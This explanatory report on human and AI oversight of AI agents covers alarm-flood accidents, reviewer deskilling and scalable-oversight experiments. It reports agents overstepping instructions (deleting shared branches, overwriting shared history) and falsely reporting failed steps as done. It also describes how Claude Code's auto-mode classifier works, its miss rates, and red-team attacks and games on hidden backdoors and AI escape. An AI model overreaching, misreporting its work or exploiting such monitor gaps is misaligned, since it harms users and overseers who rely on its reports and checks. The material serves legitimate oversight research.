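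Other remedies, such as making searchers wait before answering or showing them which areas they had not looked at, did not solve the problem. Planted cases mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones, so the method is weakest against dangers that nobody has thought of. For example, if a company planted fake requests to delete a database, its reviewers might get better at spotting deletions but not data leaks.

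Asking users to write rules in advance did not reduce the problem in the experiment with the simulated day. In its initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action. The rules could let an action through without the user's review, and users often approved the actions that were sent to them.

Managers can also change the workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, tracking whether they accept more as they tire, and making sure reviewers do not benefit from the actions they approve. Experiments going back to Mackworth support breaks, but breaks require more staff. In the earlier queueing example, three reviewers handled 30 cases an hour with an average wait of 1.8 minutes. If one of them were always resting, the other two would have no spare time and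 the queue would grow without limit. The company would need a fourth reviewer to keep waits the same.

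## Alarm floods and ignored alerts in industry, medicine and finance

Control rooms, hospital wards and trading firms used exception-based oversight long before AI agents existed. Instruments monitor a process, and staff respond when a reading crosses a limit. When these systems failed, some staff received alarms faster than they could read them, and others had stopped noticing alarms because nearly all were harmless. Some warnings went to people who had no duty to act on them, and some dangers set off no alarm. These failures need different remedies, and several can occur in the same accident.

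### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

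The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so the staff were used to working with dozens of warnings.

Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the US nuclear regulator in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. They built a full-size model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew on duty that day walk through their actions. The alarm panels were poorly organised, often hard to read and not in order of priority. An operator shorter than 95% of colleagues could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels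 from the normal position. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels to try to make sense of them.

The operators' training met every government standard, but only 5% of it was spent on simulators, which Malone and colleagues considered the best way to learn diagnosis. They blamed the equipment, procedures and training for the operators' errors, not the operators themselves. Their study can't show how much each fault contributed. Fewer alarms would have made it easier to think, but no alarm indicated the valve's true position.

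The regulator then required plants to review their control rooms, including the alarm systems. It also required a safety parameter display, a console that shows together the readings operators need to judge whether the plant is safe. According to the NRC's *Control Room Design*, the aim was to help operators prevent or cope with accidents by giving them better information. Operators can consult the console during a flood of alarms, although it doesn't stop the flood.

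### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted production at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave it. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, and one of them broke. The escaping vapour exploded about five hours after the storm.

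According to the official report, there were 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had split them perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to take in an alarm, decide what to do and do it.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms among several causes. The screens gave no overview of the process, and someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A rule for when to shut down could have helped even if the alarms had stayed unreadable, because the operators would not have needed to diagnose the fault before acting.

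### Limits on alarm rates

Two documents now set the usual targets for process plants. EEMUA 191 is a guide that a British-based association of equipment users first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009. Their main figures for a single operator are:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Acceptable average in normal running | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Most an operator can manage on average | About 2 alarms in 10 minutes |
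| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Rate at which operators are likely to abandon the alarm system | More than 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset |
| Share of alarms with the highest priority | About 5% |

By this measure, each operator at Milford Haven faced about 125 alarms in ten minutes, even with a perfect division of the work.

Many plants did not come close to these targets. *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design* (Izadi, Shah and colleagues, 2009) reproduces a comparison across several industries in which average plants had between 900 and 2,000 alarms a day, whereas EEMUA's target allows 144. At their worst, they had between 180 and 350 in ten minutes. About 35% of alarms had the highest priority, so the priority label did little to help operators decide which to handle first. These figures predate ISA-18.2, so they can't show how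 many plants meet it today.

A plant can meet a daily average of 144 alarms and still have floods, since all 144 could arrive in the same hour. To prevent this, engineers can suppress the alarms that follow from a known event. When a pump stops, for example, the operator needs to know about the pump, but not about the low flow and low pressure in every pipe it feeds.

ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response, which rules out messages that only report what the plant is doing. This is the same idea as the grouping of faults described earlier, but engineers have to know the plant well to apply it. If they delete an alarm because nobody has ever needed it, they may remove the only warning of a rare accident.

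### Drug alerts and bedside monitors

Hospitals have had a similar problem even without a sudden flood of alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, because a doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. As with approvals of permission prompts, the rate alone doesn't show how many dangers people missed.

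The evidence of harm is clearer for bedside monitors. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said in *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) that it had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. It cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical action. Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

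The reports also show problems other than constant noise. Staff had wrongly switched off an alarm in 36 events, and the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30. In 25 events, staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, and in 21 the alarm settings were wrong. These counts total more than 98 because some events had several causes. Staff may switch off alarms because too many are false, but reducing the noise would not have helped patients whose monitors had no suitable alarm.

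*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity and interrupted doctors differently for each level, while the other displayed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but doctors at the first hospital could not override these alerts, so the 100% does not measure their attention. For moderately severe alerts, which doctors could override at both hospitals, the rates were 29% and 10%. The study did not assign doctors to the hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of this gap.

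*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of a near-total block on prescribing the dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, and the researchers ended the trial early. An alert that doctors can't easily ignore therefore has to be right much more often than one they can dismiss.

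The largest improvement came from removing alarms. Nurses at Boston Medical Center found that many heart-rate warnings sounded briefly and reset themselves before anyone came. The hospital widened the limits, silenced the lower-level warnings, and made the remaining heart-rate alarms sound until a nurse dealt with them. Whalen, Covelle and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, report that audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, a drop of 89%, with no harm from missed cardiac events. The study compared a single unit for a short time before and after the change, and was too small to rule out a rise in rare deaths. It does show that staff who know which alarms are useless can remove most of them with little apparent harm.

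### Knight Capital

At the American stockbroker Knight Capital, the exception system failed before it could produce a flood of alerts. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to an update of the program that sent orders to the market.

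A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When trading opened, the eighth server therefore kept resending the same customer orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 original orders, about 1,500 a second.

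Between about 8:01 that morning and the opening of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order program and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The main obstacle was that no procedure made anyone responsible for investigating them. The volume, about one a minute, mattered less, because all the emails reported the same error and a single reader could have investigated after the first. The SEC found that including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss, as could a simple second check of the update.

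Once trading opened, Knight depended on people to notice the trouble. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made it inaccurate. Nothing connected the limit to the program sending the orders, although one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its own strategies. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

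Knight's staff noticed the exception but did not know how to deal with it. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and automatically blocked orders above its financial limits. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the exact fault behind each earlier incident. In October 2011, for instance, one trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send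 mistaken orders too.

### The Capita breach

Capita, a British outsourcing company, had an alert that worked and a team whose job was to answer it. On 22 March 2023, an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes, software on the network had raised a high-priority alert with plain warnings such as "Threat Alert – High" and a reference to the instructions an analyst should follow. ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, records what happened next:

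| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Capita's target for responding passes |
| Just over 4 hours | The attacker has control of an administrator's account |
| 58 hours | Capita cuts the infected device off from the network |
| 7 to 8 days | The attacker copies nearly a terabyte of data |
| 9 days | The attacker deploys ransomware and locks staff out |

The attacker took data about 6.6 million people. The ICO concluded that a response within four hours would probably have contained the attack, so the reversibility window had closed more than two days before Capita acted. By then, isolating the first device did little because the attacker could use other accounts. Another cause was the weakness that let the attacker move between systems. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), people had pointed out this weakness at least three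 times, and Capita had not fixed it.

In every month from November to March, Capita answered fewer than 30% of its high-priority alerts on time, against a target of 95%. It said its security team had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. In March, high-priority alerts were double the average for the previous six months, and all alerts were up 22%. But Capita did worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, than in March. The surge therefore added to a shortage of capacity that already existed.

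Capita disputed part of this account. It said its software had immediately stopped the suspicious program, and that its one-hour target was a deliberately demanding internal goal. The ICO noted that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned the automatic stop, and that the program had still run long enough to install other malicious software. The ICO also looked at 16 similar services, whose targets averaged just over an hour.

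Capita's security team often had only one analyst on duty. The ICO cites research by the training body SANS and the professional association ISACA that suggests a team handling about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift. With three eight-hour shifts, that allows 22 to 36 minutes of analyst time per alert. The ICO did not publish Capita's alert numbers, so it isn't possible to calculate how many analysts Capita needed.

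Capita's managers recognised the problem in September 2022 and approved money for improvements in January 2023, two months before the breach. The company still missed its targets for every level of alert in the six months after the breach. By early 2024 it had more than doubled its number of analysts. A team that is already behind may not be able to hire enough people before the next emergency.

### Which failures carry over to AI

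An operator of AI agents could repeat each of these failures, but the remedies depend on which one it is:

| Failure | Clearest case | Equivalent with AI agents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Milford Haven | One outage makes hundreds of agents escalate | Group cases by cause and set a rule for stopping |
| Habit | Drug alerts | Users approve prompts without reading them | Remove prompts that need no decision |
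| Wrong recipient | Knight's emails | Warnings sit in a log that nobody has to read | Give a named person a deadline to respond |
| No alarm | The valve light at Three Mile Island | An agent reports a step as done when it failed | Check the result independently |
| Too few staff | Capita | Flags wait longer than the reversibility window | Add reviewers or contain the danger automatically |

The findings on habit apply most directly to AI agents, since people approve permission prompts much as doctors override drug alerts. The Boston result suggests that removing most prompts could be safe, but the nurses there had years of experience with the same few heart-rate alarms. An agent's harmless actions are more varied, and a new version of the model may change which ones are harmless.

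The comparison with alarm floods applies less fully to AI agents because an agent can often wait for a human. A reactor or refinery keeps running while its operators read alarms, but a coding agent that has stopped for permission does no further damage. The exceptions are agents whose waiting causes harm, such as Waymo's taxis in the blackout, and agents that keep working while a monitor flags their completed actions.

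Unread warnings like Knight's emails may become more common because agents produce so much text. If an agent writes "backup failed, continuing" in the middle of a long log, the user may read only the final message and miss the warning. Sending every such line to a person would flood them with alerts. Someone has to decide in advance which warnings need a response and who must respond, which Knight had not done.

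The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position. An AI agent's summary can similarly report what the agent tried to do instead of the result. If an agent says it has revoked a former employee's access when it hasn't, even an alert, well-staffed review team with no false alarms could approve the work. A separate check that tries to log in with the old account would reveal the failure.

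When a system acts at machine speed, even a prompt human response may come too late to prevent most of the harm. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system five minutes after trading opened might still have left a loss of around $50 million. Staff could have used the 89 minutes between the first email and the start of trading to fix the fault at almost no cost.

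## Overseeing work across many fields

A reviewer with unlimited time can still approve a harmful action if they don't understand it. Extra staff and better filters help reviewers handle more cases, but not a wider range of subjects. In one day, a company's agents might ask the same reviewer to approve a database change, a clause in a lease and a statistical analysis. Under Ashby's law, the reviewer needs to have a suitable response available for each. The reviewer also has to know something about databases, leases and statistics to choose the right response, and Ashby later tried to prove that every good regulator needs such knowledge.

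### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system whose states, S, occur with fixed frequencies. The state and the regulator's response, R, together determine the outcome, Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of the system's state:

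R = h(S)

In other words, it always responds to the same state in the same way. To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes cools an overheating server and sometimes reduces its load, with different outcomes. Over all states, the first outcome occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the regulator cooled the server more often, the split might become 70% to 30%, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.88, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a state only if every response it uses there has the same outcome. Removing that variation doesn't change the outcomes, and it makes the response a function of the state.

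This is much weaker than the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of its system. A function can give the same response to many states. If stopping the machine were best in every state, a device that only stopped it would count as a "model" of the machine. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. Like the law of requisite variety, the theorem does not account for how bad an outcome is.

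The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth adds two objections in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof assumes that the regulator already knows the system's state perfectly, so it can't show that the regulator had to work the state out. The proof also concerns only behaviour, so an optimal regulator acts as if it first identified the state and then chose a response, but it may not go through those steps internally.

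### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator information in two stages. It sees some data, stores a summary, sees more data and then responds. The summary has to be a model if four conditions hold:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it.
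- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later data can pose many different problems. Whenever two sets of early data imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one of these problems has a different best response.

Under these conditions, the summary contains exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early data. Storing the difference between two sets of early data would be wasteful if both imply the same probabilities, but if they imply different ones, a regulator that stored the same summary for both would do worse than it could have on some later problem.

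The fourth condition explains why overseeing many fields is demanding. In the earlier example of the retailer's database, a reviewer who only ever has to confirm that a backup exists can forget everything else about the database, but one whose next question might concern refunds, privacy or speed has to remember much more. The result sets no limit on human reviewers, because people are not ideal regulators and can look things up or ask a colleague. But they still have to know enough to realise that a question needs asking.

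### An experiment on what judges need to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, turned Ashby's requirements into tests of AI judges, language models that check the work of other models. In one example, an assistant had three passages about building costs and told a user that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that was shown only this answer found no mistake in three attempts. When the judge was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range. A human reviewer without the passages would have had no better way to find the mistake.

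The main experiment tested what happens when a system acts on a judge's reports. Two models wrote responses to instructions with constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required format. A judge reported faults, the model revised its response, and the program counted how many constraints the new version met. The measure is the change in the share of constraints met after one revision, so −0.120 is a fall of 12 percentage points:

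| What the judge saw besides the response | Change in share of constraints met |
|---|---|
| None of the constraints | −0.120 |
| A random 63% of them | +0.042 |
| All of them | +0.048 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 63% of the constraints. The remaining 37% added 0.006, or about three constraints out of some 470, which could easily be chance. This suggests that a judge can stop doing harm long before it knows everything relevant. It doesn't show that a partly informed judge is useful, because telling the models to revise without a judge gained 0.059. The result also comes from a single run, and the judge saw the partial list in a different format from the full one. An average can also hide the harm from missing knowledge, since the omitted 37% might include the most important constraint.

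An uninformed judge did harm mainly by objecting to work that was correct. In a larger test with 1,664 constraints, revisions based on its reports fixed 90 violations but broke 331 constraints that the original responses had met. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. A reviewer outside their field could do similar damage by demanding changes to sound work.

A more expensive judge did not make up for missing source material. In a test of whether claims matched their sources, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did when given the whole source, but raised slightly more false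 alarms. Irrelevant material of the same length raised false alarms by 69% compared with no source.

These results support Ashby's general point about information better than they support his mathematics. The constraints gave the judge information about the task but no additional ways to respond, so the experiment does not directly test requisite variety. Kumar and colleagues also committed to 83 specific predictions beforehand and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard they had set, and most of the numerical predictions derived from the theory failed.

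### What laboratory work demands

The fieldwork by Passi and Singh shows how much one reviewer may need to know about one case. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent used video of fruit flies to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). The agent had to turn positions into speeds, smooth them, apply a cutoff and exclude periods when the fly wasn't walking.

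The lead researcher had a quick way to check this work. A walking fly moves its left and right front legs alternately, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check is easy for someone who knows how flies walk, but other reviewers might not think of it.

It also misses some errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program still runs normally and the graph looks plausible. To catch this, a reviewer needs to know about both languages as well as flies.

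Users can instead supply their knowledge in advance, and the team debated how much to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and file conventions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Writing a maximal prompt takes much the same expertise as reviewing the result, so this approach doesn't help a company that turned to an agent because it had no expert. Passi and Singh studied a single laboratory in detail, so their cases show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

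They recommend that organisations using agents for high-stakes work identify the expertise needed to judge it. A company could then send each case to a specialist, but cases would wait longer on average. In the earlier example, three interchangeable reviewers handled 30 cases an hour with an average wait of 1.8 minutes. If each reviewer could handle only one kind of case and received ten an hour, the average wait would be 8 minutes, because one specialist could be idle while another had a queue.

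### Losing skill by handling only exceptions

Even a reviewer who starts as an expert may not stay one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to take over when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine work, but it also removes the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge warned that operators at the time were relying on skills from years of manual control, experience their successors would not have.

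Exception-based oversight of AI has the same weakness. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and loses the judgement that comes from writing them. It is less clear how quickly this happens or whether it always does.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, sometimes with AI software that highlights suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2025 study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign rather than proof, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

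A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this change was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a true fall to about 23%.

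These doctors still performed every examination themselves. A reviewer who sees only exceptions may stop doing the underlying work, so the colonoscopy example could understate the problem.

Experiments on learning suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But it also describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant improved later test scores. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had used it to generate text lost their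 gains. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.

The greater long-term risk may be to beginners. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and never learn to do the work. A company that gives all its ordinary cases to agents also removes the work its future reviewers would have trained on.

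The World Economic Forum article proposes regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This would leave less time for reviewing. If the three reviewers in the queueing example each spent a tenth of their hours on practice, their average utilisation would rise from 67% to 74%. Reading a random sample of ordinary cases would keep them familiar with normal work and help measure what the filter misses, but it would not give them the same practice as doing the work themselves, such as writing a contract.

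### Overseeing a more capable system

Some agents already do certain work better than any available reviewer. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. In debate, one of the main proposals, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

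Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first. Each model in the chain supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer:

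| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate at this gap, but it is barely above the 50% that a judge would get right by picking sides at random. A chain also fails if any step fails, as with the stages an escalated case passes through.

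These were simplified games between models that are now old, with opponents that deceived only because they were prompted to, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The differences between the games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little advantage. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked.

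Debate has since shown some benefit for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two AI models, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

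When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this position. So is a reviewer who asks an agent to justify its proposed action. A second model arguing against the action might help, though 57.6% accuracy is still too low for dangerous decisions.

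Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

### When checking is easier than doing

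An overseer doesn't always need to match the system's ability, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a satisfying assignment, a set of true-or-false values that makes a logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, far too many to try one by one. But if an AI supplies one that works, anyone can confirm it by putting the values into the formula, without knowing how the AI found it.

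This works when an answer comes with evidence that is short enough to check and settles the question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checking a model's intermediate steps has worked best in mathematical reasoning, where each step can have a verifiable answer, and that open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. Even in the laboratory, the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group produced an acceptable number by an unacceptable method, which an easy check of the number would have missed.

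People also make mistakes when they check claims, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses two error rates, one for how often a check passes a false claim and one for how often a person carries out the check wrongly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 15% of the time and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But a reviewer who doesn't understand the field may make the same mistake in all three, in which case the extra checks add little protection.

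It is usually harder to check that something is absent than that it is present. A program can pass a thousand tests and still have a fault that one more test would reveal. When the retailer's agent proposes to delete an old table, a reviewer can test whether the backup works by restoring it. But to confirm that nobody needs the table, the reviewer has to know every way the company uses it. A month of database records might show no activity because the accounts department reads the table only once a quarter.

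## AI systems as first reviewers

People do not have time to judge every case that agents send them, and they often lack the expertise. An organisation can have an AI reviewer judge the cases first and pass on to people only those it does not settle. In Beer's terms this is amplification, because the AI reviewer adds its own responses to the team's, whereas a filter only selects which cases reach the team.

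An AI first reviewer can greatly reduce the work left for people. In the earlier queueing example, three people handled 30 cases an hour at four minutes each. If an AI reviewer settled 90% of them, one person could handle the remaining three cases an hour, with an average wait of one minute. But those cases would probably be harder than average. If each took 12 minutes, that person would be busy 60% of the time and the average wait would be 18 minutes.

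### How auto mode reviews an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Actions on an allow-list, such as reading files and searching text, go ahead at once because they can't change anything. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
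2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of other agents. A fast check answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast check flags the action, a slower check takes the same input and reasons in writing before it decides.
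5. If the slower check also objects, the agent receives a denial with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
6. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode's classifier would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

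The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and keeps out malicious instructions planted in web pages. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a test of agents that overstepped their instructions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier can't tell whether an agent looked up the number of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

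### What the slower check gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for both checks in March 2026:

| Measure | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The 52 overeager actions, in which an agent overstepped its instructions, came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be most likely to miss. Anthropic artificially generated the attempts to leak data and disguised many of them.

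The slower check raises the miss rate because it can overturn a block but not an approval. Suppose the classifier reviewed all the actions in the earlier base-rate example, 100,000 a day with 10 of them dangerous. The slower check would remove about 8,100 false alarms a day and let through about one more dangerous action. It is worth having if that extra miss does less harm than the false alarms would. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to try again, so the check is worth having for most coding work, but perhaps not if the miss could destroy a company's main database.

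The slower check also determines how often the system contacts people. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless work alone would produce 20 denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions. If the fast check's decisions were final, harmless work would produce that many after about 235.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without realising that the agent would overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about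 the user's systems.

In March, Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise bypass the checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approved every action. The later experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, suggests that few users are that careful. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

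### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

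The result on the separate set is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to those attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use. The 7% is also not comparable with the earlier 17%, which came from agents that were trying to help and went too far. Such overreach may be harder to recognise than an attack, and in the March tests the classifier missed it three times as often as it missed attempts to leak data.

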